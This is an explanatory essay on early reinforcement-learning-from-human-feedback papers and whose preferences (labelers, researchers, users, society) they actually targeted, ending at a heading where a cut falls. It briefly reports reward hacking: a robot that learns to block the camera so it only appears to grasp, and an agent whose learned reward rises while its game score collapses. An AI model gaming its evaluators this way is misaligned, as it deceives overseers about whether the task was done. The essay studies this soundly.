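# Whose preferences the early papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback said they were targeting

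## How human preferences enter training, and whose they can be

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs from an AI model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and companies now use it to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

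Reinforcement learning from human feedback suits tasks in which people can recognize a good result but cannot write a rule for it. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where it is unclear how to turn the sensor readings into a score. A hand-written score also comes from somebody, but other people can read it and argue with it. Nobody can tell from a score fitted to thousands of choices whose choices they were. Whoever runs the training decides, if only by default, which people make those choices and what instructions they follow.

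Researchers who published on RLHF between 2017 and 2022 differed on whose preferences to train for, and some were more explicit about it than others. A paper's stated target is the people whose preferences the researchers say they are training for. These may not be the people whose judgement shaped the model.

### Demonstrations, comparisons, optimization

The three-step version of RLHF comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), usually known as the InstructGPT paper. It describes how OpenAI researchers further trained GPT-3, the company's 2020 large language model, to follow written instructions.

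Training began with demonstrations. Labelers (people a lab hires to compare, rate or write outputs) wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers.

Next, the model produced several answers to each prompt in a larger set of about 33,000, and labelers ranked the answers from best to worst. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and used them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. That number should be higher for the answer people would prefer.

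In the last step, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores. The researchers subtracted a penalty when the model drifted far from the version trained on demonstrations. Without such a penalty, a model can start producing outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. No person judges anything at this stage, and the roughly 31,000 prompts OpenAI used for it had no human labels.

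Not every version uses demonstrations from labelers. Christiano and colleagues used none, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. All the versions use a reward model, which evaluates most of the behavior during training. Christiano and colleagues, for example, collected human feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions with its environment.

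### The preference formula

A formula connects the reward model's numbers to people's choices. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of outputs A and B. The probability that a person picks A is then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(r_B - r_A)}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. It is 73% if A's score is 1 higher and 88% if it is 2 higher. Only the difference matters, much as in the Elo ratings of chess players, a comparison that Christiano and colleagues draw. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. In training, the researchers already have the choices and search for the scores that make those choices most probable.

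The formula does not include who made each judgment. Christiano and colleagues fitted their rewards to triples of two video clips and a choice between them. Stiennon and colleagues fitted theirs to a post, two summaries and the labeler's choice. Stiennon's team knew who had made each choice, because they tracked each labeler's performance, but they did not give the reward model that information.

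A 60% probability of preferring A could describe one person who wavers and picks A six times out of ten, or ten people with settled views, six of whom prefer A. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) spells out the usual interpretation, in which the formula gives the chance that an annotator drawn at random from "the population" picks A. That chance depends on which population is meant, and the formula does not name one.

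In practice, the standard method treats disagreement among annotators as noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write that it implicitly assumes that humans share an intuition that can be recovered, that annotators are interchangeable, and that their conflicting choices are noisy observations of the same truth. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, count the labeler's identity as "hidden context", their term for anything that affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model.

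*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reanalyzes the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released, adding a term for each labeler. This term sets only how strongly a labeler's choices depend on the difference in quality. The model uses the same quality values for every labeler, so it can represent differences in decisiveness but not opposite tastes.

### An invented example

Suppose a lab asks ten labelers to compare two answers to the same question, one concise and one hedged. Six prefer the concise answer and four the hedged one. For the formula to predict a 60% preference for the concise answer, that answer's score has to exceed the hedged answer's by ln(6/4) ≈ 0.41, so the fitted reward favors the concise answer.

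The researchers who run the project prefer hedged answers. Trying to weed out careless work, they check the labelers' choices against their own and drop three people who disagree with them, all of whom had picked the concise answer. Four of the seven remaining labelers prefer the hedged answer, so the new fit favors it by ln(4/3) = 0.29. Dropping the three labelers has reversed which answer the fit favors, although nobody has changed their mind or relabeled anything.

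Optimization can greatly magnify reward gaps as small as 0.41 and 0.29. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the policy that training would reach at its theoretical optimum. It multiplies the starting odds between two answers by the exponential of the reward gap divided by the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty weight of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would end up choosing the concise one by about 3,300 to 1. After the three labelers leave, it would choose the hedged one by about 315 to 1. Real training doesn't reach that optimum, so these ratios are a rough upper limit, but there is no reason to expect a 60–40 split among labelers to produce a 60–40 split in the model's answers.

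The result also depends on which answers the lab compares. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, if the lab compares all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. Suppose all ten labelers also judge a third answer, a flat refusal. The six who like concision rank the answers concise, hedged, refusal, and the other four rank them hedged, refusal, concise. The concise answer beats each of the others 6 to 4, so its average win rate is 60%. The hedged answer wins 40% of the time against the concise one and 100% against the refusal, which averages to 70%. The reward model therefore ranks the hedged answer first, even though no labelers were removed and six of the ten prefer the concise one.

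It is harder to tell how much of this happens in real projects. Labs rarely have ten labels for one pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label per comparison, so the "vote" takes place across many similar comparisons and the reward model has to generalize from it, which it may do badly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models score two responses about as far apart when annotators disagree as when they agree, which would make the real gap larger than 0.41. But Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the workers who agreed least with the researchers "did not help" the reward model's accuracy. I take this as mild evidence that on a narrow task such as summarization, the choice of labelers matters less than the invented numbers suggest. However, the researchers had been firing their lowest performers all along, and accuracy doesn't measure which way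 a reward model leans.

### Five points at which judgement enters

Selection is only one of the places where somebody's judgement gets into the model. There are five:

- Choice of prompts. Somebody decides what the model practices on, and with it how much room there is for disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit forums that the general population can understand. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let 1,500 participants write their own prompts, and found that asking them for a conversation about their values, or about something controversial, significantly changed the topics they raised.
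- Labeling instructions, the written criteria for what counts as a better output. OpenAI's models sometimes hedged on simple questions that had a fairly clear answer. In the InstructGPT paper the researchers put this down partly to their own instructions, which told labelers to reward "epistemic humility".
- Selection of labelers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested candidates on (among other things) how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%.
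- The labels. However detailed the instructions, the labeler still has to choose. Often this means guessing at user intent, that is, at what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, from the prompt alone.
- The final evaluation. Somebody has to declare the trained model better, and Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to leave this to the same labelers who supplied the training data. Good marks from them show that the model fits their judgements, and leave open whether those judgements capture what the researchers care about. The criteria can change at this point too. OpenAI had labelers put helpfulness first during training, then truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

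### The candidates

Different people can control each of these points, so several groups could turn out to be the ones whose preferences the model satisfies.

The simplest candidate is the person who sets the task and judges whether the system is achieving their goal. If that person also gives all the feedback, there is hardly any gap between the preferences being targeted and those expressed in the feedback. Researchers are another candidate. They write the labeling instructions, select the labelers and answer their questions, so the researchers' views can reach the model even if they never label anything. The labelers make the actual choices. Customers pay to use a model through the lab's programming interface (API) and may build products on it for their own end users, whose interests can differ from the customers'. The widest candidate is people in general, including those who never use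 the model but live with its effects.

None of these groups has a single set of preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. The majority prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. The company could truthfully say that it trains on its customers' preferences, even though most users gain a little while poorer students lose information they depend on.

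Whether the choice of group matters depends on how much people disagree. Kirk and colleagues asked participants from 75 countries to rate, from 0 to 100, how much various qualities matter in a language model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. Alignment with the participant's own values averaged 54, with answers scattered across the whole scale. Changing the group of labelers probably has little effect on a model that corrects grammar, but could have a large effect on one that discusses abortion. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested reward models on controversial topics and found them poorly aligned with several demographic groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people to vary whose feedback a model learned from, and concluded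 that the raters' demographics and the technical design of the training together determine how the model behaves.

Recruiting a sample that represents people in general is also hard in practice. Kirk and colleagues tried to recruit widely, but they acknowledge that their sample still leans White, Western and educated, and includes only English speakers.

### Two uses of "alignment"

Researchers often describe RLHF as a method of alignment, a word they have used in two senses. The first is getting a system to do what a given person intends. The InstructGPT researchers adopted this sense from a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues, and aimed for models that act as the user intends. The second is getting a system to respect human values, which involves people other than the user. Kirk and colleagues define alignment broadly enough to cover both, as steering AI behavior towards "a set of preferences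 or values".

Doing what a user intends can conflict with respecting human values when the user wants something harmful. A model that writes convincing medical misinformation on request has done what its user intended, but most people would say that it has not respected human values. InstructGPT's developers reported that in most cases the models followed an instruction even if that could lead to harm.

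In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel drew finer distinctions between alignment with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. He argued for seeking fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. Researchers who target intent can name whoever typed the prompt as the person whose intent counts, although a labeler will usually have to guess what that person wanted. If they target values instead, they have to say whose values count and how to combine them when they conflict.

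## The person who sets the task: preference learning in 2017 and 2018

The 2017 paper on simulated robots and Atari games mixes the language of intent with the language of values. In its introduction, Christiano and colleagues warned that a hand-written reward can produce behavior that scores well "without actually satisfying our preferences". They tied this to recent concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL [reinforcement learning] systems", and hoped to communicate "our actual objectives" to machines. In their conclusion they looked forward to powerful systems working "in the service of complex human values". They did not explain who "we" were, and the word could mean the researchers, whoever uses the system, or everybody.

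Their mathematical setup is much narrower. It has one agent and one "human overseer", who compares short clips of the agent's behavior. The agent's goal is to produce behavior that this person prefers while asking as few questions as possible. More exactly, the overseer's preferences come from a reward function $r$ if the overseer prefers clip 1 to clip 2 whenever

$$\sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(o^2_t, a^2_t)$$

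where $o$ is what the agent observes at each moment and $a$ is what it does. If the researchers know $r$, they can grade the agent by how much of it the agent collects. If they don't, they state a goal in ordinary language and ask a person how well the behavior fulfills it. Suppose two overseers choose differently on the same pair. No single $r$ can then satisfy the condition for both of them, and the definition has nothing to cover that case.

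The abstract of Christiano and colleagues' paper refers to "(non-expert) human preferences". The phrase is mostly a claim about cost and skill, though it looks like one about ordinary people. The contractors were unfamiliar with the environments and the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing. They were showing that cheap feedback from people without special training is good enough, which is a separate matter from whether those people should decide what the robot does.

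### What the contractors did

For each task, the contractors received a description of one or two sentences and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and an average comparison took three to five seconds. The researchers instructed them to "select the one in which better things happen" and gave them a guide to what "better" meant. For the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the first priority was for the robot's center to move to the right, with its height as the tiebreaker. In Pong, it was good to knock the ball past the orange paddle and bad to let it past the green one. On the Atari tasks, contractors first had to play the game themselves for five minutes, because it is hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. Contractors could click "tie" or "can't tell", and the researchers excluded the "can't tell" pairs from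 the data.

Most of this guide restates in plain English a goal that already existed. The standard tasks come with a built-in reward. For Atari it is based on the game's points, and for the robots it is a simple function of positions, distances and speeds. The researchers hid this reward from the agent during training, then used it to grade the agent afterward. They also removed the rule that ends an episode when a robot falls over, because it would have leaked information about the goal.

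Parallel runs replaced the contractors with a program that answered every comparison by looking up the hidden reward. On the robots, 700 human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number from the program, or slightly worse.

The program is the ideal labeler in these experiments, so a contractor's personal taste, such as enjoying watching the Hopper go left, would count as a mistake. The researchers allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Contractors labeling the same Atari run were sometimes inconsistent with one another, and the researchers listed this, along with human error, as a possible reason for the weaker results. They thought a better pipeline for outsourcing labels might fix it. Treating disagreement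 as a problem to fix seems right when the question is factual, such as whether a ball went past a paddle.

Human judgement did change some results. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely earns any points. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the agent they trained did better than one trained on the real score. On the Ant, a four-legged robot, human feedback significantly outperformed the program's feedback, apparently because the researchers had asked contractors to prefer a robot that was "standing upright". In both cases, human feedback helped the agent pursue the goal that the benchmark already had. The researchers also removed the penalty for large torques from the original robot rewards, because people cannot see torques in a video.

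Not all of the feedback came from contractors:

| Tasks | Where the goal came from | Who compared the clips | How the researchers judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six simulated robots, including the Hopper and the Ant | The benchmark's reward, restated by the researchers | Contractors | Hidden reward |
| Two more robots, Reacher and Cheetah | The benchmark's reward | One of the researchers, for lack of time | Hidden reward |
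| Seven Atari games | The game's score, restated by the researchers | Contractors | Hidden reward |
| New behaviors: a backflip, moving forward on one leg, keeping level with other cars in Enduro | The researchers | The researchers | Watching the result |

The new behaviors come closest to the formal setup, because the people who wanted the backflip also judged it. They taught it to the Hopper with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. There was no hidden reward to check their judgments against, so they alone decided whether a backflip was good.

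Enduro best illustrates how little the labelers' own preferences mattered on the other tasks. The instructions in the contractors' guide are to reward passing as many cars as possible. The guide also has an entry for an "even mode", in which the car should neither pass anyone nor be passed. (Christiano and colleagues reported that they gave the feedback for this behavior themselves, so it is unclear how much contractors used the entry.) The same person could label for both versions without any change in their own preferences. Because the goal was fixed in advance, the labeler's job was to convey it accurately, and the question of whose preferences the agent was learning hardly came up.

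### Two announcements

DeepMind and OpenAI announced the work a day apart in June 2017, and both used broader language than the formal setup supports. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) named "how we allow humans to tell a system what we want it to do" as a central question. The wording equates the "humans" who tell the system what to do with the "we" who want it done. The post then described a procedure in which a single human operator's preferences shape the agent. It closed by calling possible improvements, such as letting people give feedback in natural language, a step towards AI "that works with and for all of humanity".

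In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray wrote that the algorithm can "infer what humans want". They moved from one person to people in general, but wrote more about the one person. They warned that the algorithm's performance is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look ...". In their example, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped the evaluators judge depth. The algorithm had failed to capture what one person wanted, and it would have failed whoever that person was.

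The DeepMind announcement also misstates who gave some of the feedback. Leike, Martic and Legg wrote that in some cases 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was enough, including for new behaviors such as backflips. The body of the 2017 paper credits the backflip to feedback "from the authors", though its introduction makes much the same claim about a non-expert human. Christiano and colleagues may have meant that nobody needs to be an expert at backflips to recognize one, but that reading doesn't fit the announcement, which describes the teachers as humans "with no technical experience". Who gave the feedback probably made no difference to the robot, since almost anyone can tell whether it landed upright. But from the start, public descriptions of the method could misidentify the people who gave the feedback.

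### One agent, one user

The next year, three of the 2017 authors and three colleagues explicitly named the user as the person whose preferences they had in mind. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) defined the agent alignment problem as a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" They proposed to solve it with a reward model trained on the user's feedback.

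This plan assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data, much as an image classifier learns to tell cats from dogs without anyone writing down rules. It also assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Both assumptions concern a person who has intentions and judges results by them. The plan has no separate labeler, unlike the later InstructGPT project, whose researchers adopted the definition.

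Leike and colleagues explicitly left out what they called the "preference payload", meaning the preferences an agent is aligned with, as opposed to the method for aligning it. They put three questions outside the paper's scope "despite their obvious importance": whose preferences the agent should follow, how to aggregate and trade off different users' preferences, and when the agent should disobey. They limited themselves to "aligning a single agent to a single user". They claimed that the method was agnostic to the ethical paradigm, the user's preferences and the legal or social framework, as long as people could supply enough feedback, but conceded in parentheses that the payload might affect how much feedback that would take.

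Other people appear in the paper only from the user's point of view. The outcomes an agent must avoid include injuring a nearby human and sending an email that a personal assistant should never write. Leike and colleagues hoped that a good enough reward model would rule these out, because people judge them bad from an intuitive understanding of what the user would not want. This works fairly well for a decent user, but if the user doesn't mind injuring the bystander, whether the agent should avoid the injury depends on when an agent should disobey, which is one of the questions Leike and colleagues set aside.

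For tasks too large for one person to judge, "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) suggested training other agents to help. A user who wants a fantasy novel can't read every draft, so helper agents, also trained by the user, would summarize the plot, check the spelling and comment on the prose. As tasks grew, the user would do a smaller share of the judging, but the agents would still be meant to follow the user's intentions.

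It was easy in 2018 to measure whether a reward model was aligned, because researchers were still mostly working on games, which had scores that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up to the 2017 experiments, again used the game's score to evaluate the results and to simulate human preferences, and called it the "true" reward, in quotation marks. Leike and colleagues reproduced plots from that work comparing the learned reward with the game score in nine games. They described the reward model as well-aligned in games such as Beamrider and Q*bert and poorly aligned in others such as Breakout. In another plot, a new agent trained against a frozen reward model earned more and more learned reward while its game score plummeted.

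### The case for leaving the question open

Leike and colleagues did not argue at length for setting the payload aside, but Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, had made that case a few months earlier. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he proposed that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Solving this problem gets the AI to try to do the right thing without settling what the right thing is.

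Christiano compared the AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect and still be aligned in his sense. Suppose the assistant buys apples for a person who prefers oranges, thinking that the person likes apples. Christiano would still call the assistant aligned, because the assistant was trying to get the person what they wanted. An aligned assistant would also try to find out what the person prefers, weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying it would be to ask.

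Christiano accepted that a broader definition of alignment would be defensible. He preferred the narrow one because the broad one includes many other problems that he thought were much less urgent and likely to need totally different techniques. He wanted a term for the narrow problem, even if it wasn't "alignment", to distinguish it from problems such as understanding what humans want or "solving philosophy".

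There are good reasons to leave open whose preferences a system should follow. Deciding that a capable system should serve the public, or the poorest, or the result of a vote doesn't help much if nobody knows how to make it try to do what any particular person wants. The researchers who can develop a method for that also have no special authority to choose whose preferences it follows, and by leaving the choice open they avoid making it for everyone else. The two versions of Enduro are a small piece of evidence that developing the method can be separated from choosing the preferences, since the same algorithm learned to overtake other cars or keep level with them, depending on the feedback.

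Christiano himself acknowledged a weakness in the argument. He called his definition "extremely imprecise" and thought the phrase "what H wants" was even more problematic than "trying". He considered working out what the phrase means, precisely enough to guide an AI's behavior, part of the alignment problem. So even under the narrow definition, the technical problem includes some philosophy. For example, H might want one thing now and another on reflection, and an AI trying to do what H wants has to act on one of them.

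### Gabriel's reply

Iason Gabriel, whom Leike and colleagues had thanked along with Christiano for detailed feedback, called the assumption behind this division of labor the "simple thesis" in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The thesis is that researchers can solve the technical problem first and "load" whatever values they like afterwards. He added that people who hold it sometimes take it to mean that the philosophical questions can wait.

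One of Gabriel's objections is that the choice of method may limit which values an agent can be given. A reinforcement learning agent maximizes a total, which fits moral theories that do the same, such as utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. It fits less well with theories built on rights, which forbid certain acts even when they would increase the total, or with theories that ask only that everyone have enough. Gabriel wrote that it "may be difficult" to guarantee respect for rights in agents of this kind, and that the simple thesis might still be a sound design principle if researchers consciously worked towards it.

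Leike and colleagues had partly answered Gabriel's objection in their own paper. If a moral theory counts at least one history (a complete record of what the agent observed and did) as acceptable, there is a reward function whose optimal policy always stays within the acceptable histories. This function gives a reward every few steps if and only if the history so far is acceptable. The acceptable histories could be only those in which nobody's rights are violated, so in principle a reward can express a ban as easily as a total to be maximized. They acknowledged that this is harder in practice, because the reward model has to be able to represent such a function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalize it correctly. Gabriel's objection therefore still applies to what is feasible, though it is hard to say how serious it is, since neither paper tests a moral constraint.

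Gabriel's other objection seems stronger. Some researchers hoped to avoid choosing moral principles by having an agent learn from people, either by imitating a moral expert or by inferring values from the behavior of large numbers of people. Gabriel replied that the question of what to align AI with "simply returns in different guises". Someone must still choose the expert, or decide whose behavior goes into the data and whether to include people who are manifestly unethical. A description of what people choose also cannot settle what they ought to choose, because they could all be mistaken.

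He also doubted that a user's intentions are the right target, even for one person and one agent. People can intend harmful things or form intentions based on bad information, and a very fast system may have to act before anyone has formed an intention. He still thought researchers were entirely right to work on closing the gap between literal instructions and what people mean by them.

The later paper *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) started from Leike and colleagues' definition and gave a practical reason why the target matters to engineers. Data about different targets differ in cost and reliability, so the choice can affect which technical approach is feasible. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, observed that most technical discussion still assumed one person and one agent, and argued that alignment with the values of a whole society also needs serious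 thought. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, similarly argued that separating the technical from the normative is convenient for limiting a paper's scope but obscures how the two interact.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, that interaction begins when a second person gives feedback. When one user supplies all the comparisons, Christiano's separation works well, and a researcher can improve the reward model without an opinion about the user's goals. With several people, the standard training formula merges their choices into one score, so the technical method includes an answer to Leike and colleagues' question about how to aggregate preferences. The 2017 experiments pooled several contractors' choices in this way, which did no harm because the contractors were all trying to convey the same goal.

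## The researchers' own judgement: the summarization studies

Unlike a game, a summary has no built-in score. When OpenAI researchers moved reinforcement learning from human feedback from games to text in 2019, they aimed for their own idea of quality, which labelers knew only as far as the researchers managed to explain it. Ziegler and colleagues gave GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, four tasks. Two were to continue a passage of fiction in a set style, either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. The other two were to summarize news articles and to summarize Reddit posts. Long Reddit posts often end with the writer's own short version, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read").

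The labelers worked through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and chose the best of four outputs. The researchers explained the tasks to Scale with short written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had labeled themselves. For Reddit posts, they asked for summaries that were useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on their own. They counted it against a summary if it included information not in the post.

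### Labelers who rewarded copying

After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to the Reddit posters' own 96% of the time. An even cruder method takes the first three sentences of the post. Labelers preferred the result to the posters' summaries 97% of the time, and narrowly preferred it to the trained model's summaries too.

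One of the two explanations Ziegler's team gave is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. The team checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model themselves and found 26 accurate from the model that copied most, compared with 11 from a version that paraphrased more. Someone who cares mainly about accuracy might agree with the labelers here.

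But this doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. The researchers concluded that there was a "mismatch between the notion of quality we wanted our model to learn" and the one labelers applied. They suspected that some labelers looked for copied text as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

To measure the mismatch, two researchers relabeled a sample of 100 comparisons that five labelers had each answered. Guessing among four options gives 25% agreement. On Reddit summaries, researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time, labelers with each other 46%, and a researcher with a labeler 38%. On the positive-and-happy task the figures were 62%, 38% and 44%. (These come from the appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates between researchers and labelers, but in the appendix those are the rates between labelers.)

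Whether labelers agreed more with each other or with the researchers matters more than the exact rates of agreement. If the labelers had the same idea of quality as the researchers and were just less careful, two labelers would agree less often than a labeler and a researcher, since both labelers could slip. The results for the positive-and-happy task fit this pattern. On summaries, labelers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a standard of their own. The gap is 8 points, with margins of 2 and 5 points on the two rates, so this is only suggestive.

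Scale's quality control may have made the problem worse. Scale first taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected comparisons on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these comparisons into the work of a larger pool of freelancers and dropped those who did badly on them. It only sometimes checked anyone's work against the researchers' labels. If the trusted labelers liked copied sentences, this filter would have favored freelancers who liked them too.

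An accident showed that a rule could affect what the model learned when the researchers did write it down. They had told labelers on the positive-and-happy task to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. A bug then flipped the sign of the reward, which trained the model to write what labelers would like least, and it quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text.

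### "According to our judgments"

Ziegler's team had routinely checked their models with their own labels in the 2019 study, because they trusted themselves to do the task honestly, but had felt "epistemically uneasy" about publishing the results. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues made the researchers' judgement the stated goal. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2020 paper had worked on the 2019 study. They defined the task as producing summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (roughly 35 words) that are "as good as possible, according to our judgments". They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to somebody who can read only the summary. They explained that they hired labelers because they had limited capacity to make the comparisons themselves.

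So the researchers were the stated target and the labelers were their stand-ins. The team built the procedure around this:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves. They also hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements with them, and only then drafted instructions for a larger group.
2. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. On some of these they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen, and why. The researchers kept those who passed a minimum threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers.
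3. During the main work, each labeler first wrote down what they took a summary to mean before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities. They then marked on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.
4. The researchers gave labelers feedback, talked through hard cases in a chat room, office hours and video calls, and occasionally relabeled comparisons to measure each labeler's agreement with them. They fired the lowest performers.

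They also paid by the hour, whatever the number of comparisons, which weakens the incentive to take shortcuts.

The instructions list six qualities in rough order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The researchers added that they had no hard and fast rules for trading these off, and told labelers, "This is something you'll pick up through practice and feedback". The written instructions therefore didn't explain how to decide close calls, and labelers had to learn this from the researchers' reactions.

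One close comparison concerns a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears that she will cry in front of her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble getting her bridal party together. One summary covers both the dress and the bridal party but says that she doubts whether to try on dresses, which she never quite says. The other is accurate but mentions only the crying. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second. The instructions rank essence first and accuracy third, which favors the first summary, but a reader who puts accuracy first could reasonably disagree.

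The researchers' judgement also influenced which reward model they used. For each labeler, they worked out a confidence level above which they expected that person's choices to match their own 80% of the time. They trained several reward models from different random starting points and picked the one that performed best on labels above these confidence levels.

### What the agreement rates can show

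Stiennon's team reported agreement rates for several groups of comparisons. Each comparison is a choice between two summaries, so guessing would give 50% agreement, and the rates can't be compared with those from 2019. The margins are one standard error.

| Comparisons | Labeler and researcher | Two labelers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two summaries from the same small model, trained on demonstrations only | 77% ± 2 | 69% ± 2 | 73% ± 4 |
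| Training data for the reward model | 73% ± 3 | 72% | not reported |
| Final evaluation on Reddit posts | 73% ± 3 | 73% ± 2 | not reported |
| Hardest pairs | about 65% (weakest labelers) | not reported | about 65% |
| Easiest pairs | about 85% (best labelers) | not reported | about 80% |
| Cases the researchers had discussed | – | – | about 95% |

The researchers put the first row in the main text, as evidence that their labelers were good. It contains the most comparisons that researchers had labeled. It seems to show that labelers matched the researchers better than the researchers matched each other, but some arithmetic suggests caution. Take one comparison, and let $p$ be the share of researchers who would pick summary A and $q$ the share of labelers who would. If people choose independently, then

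$$\text{agreement between groups} = \frac{\text{agreement among researchers} + \text{agreement among labelers}}{2} - (p-q)^2$$

The last term can only lower the result, so agreement between the groups cannot exceed the average of the two within-group rates. For the first row that average is 71%, but the reported agreement between the groups is 77%. The excess is about twice its standard error, so it might be due to chance. The three rates may also come from different mixes of people and comparisons, for instance if researchers mostly labeled alongside the better labelers. In either case, the first row doesn't show that labelers knew the researchers' preferences better than the researchers did.

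The formula is more useful for comparing the two studies. It also holds for four options, with a longer last term. In 2019, the average for Reddit summaries was about 54% and the agreement between the groups was 38%, a gap of about 15 points. Carelessness and a different standard could both have contributed. There is no such gap in the 2020 figures: labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as with each other, both on the training data and in the final evaluation. The new procedure seems to have worked, in that labelers chose much as the researchers would have.

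The majority choice of three labelers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. If there were a fixed set of correct answers and labelers departed from it only through independent mistakes, a majority of three would reach about 81%. The shortfall could mean that labelers shared some disagreements with the researchers, or that some pairs of summaries were close to a coin toss for everybody, in which case extra votes don't help.

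The larger reward model agreed with researchers 78% of the time on the comparisons in the first row, and with individual labelers 71% of the time. The margins of error are wide, but a model that learns from many labelers can average out their mistakes, so it may agree with the researchers more often than a typical labeler does.

These rates cannot show that the researchers' judgement was right. Stiennon's team selected labelers who agreed with them, trained them to agree, and then measured agreement, so a high rate shows that the selection and training succeeded. The rate would be just as high if the researchers had odd taste in summaries and taught it effectively.

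The rates also don't show that there was one judgement to pass on. Two researchers chose differently on 27% of the comparisons in the first row, so "our judgments" covers several people with somewhat different views. The 95% rate after discussion may mean that most disagreements were oversights, fixed once somebody pointed them out. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, advise caution about this figure, because psychologists have found that groups often converge from a desire to conform rather than because they have found a better answer. Having the researchers label new cases separately after their discussions would help to distinguish these explanations, since pressure to conform should have less effect on cases that nobody has discussed.

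Agreement also depends heavily on which summaries people compare. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) re-examined the comparisons that Stiennon's team released in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. On one pair, about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip, 22 labelers split 11 to 11. On another, about dating a married man, all 22 chose the same summary. A project can raise its agreement rate without better labelers by comparing summaries of very different quality.

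Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The set with a spread of agreement levels produced the most accurate model, ahead of the set with the highest agreement, and the set with the lowest agreement did clearly worst. They argue that maximizing agreement leaves mostly easy comparisons, which teach a model only superficial lessons. Their finding concerns how well a reward model predicts labelers' choices and doesn't settle whose choices those should be.

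### The people who wrote the posts

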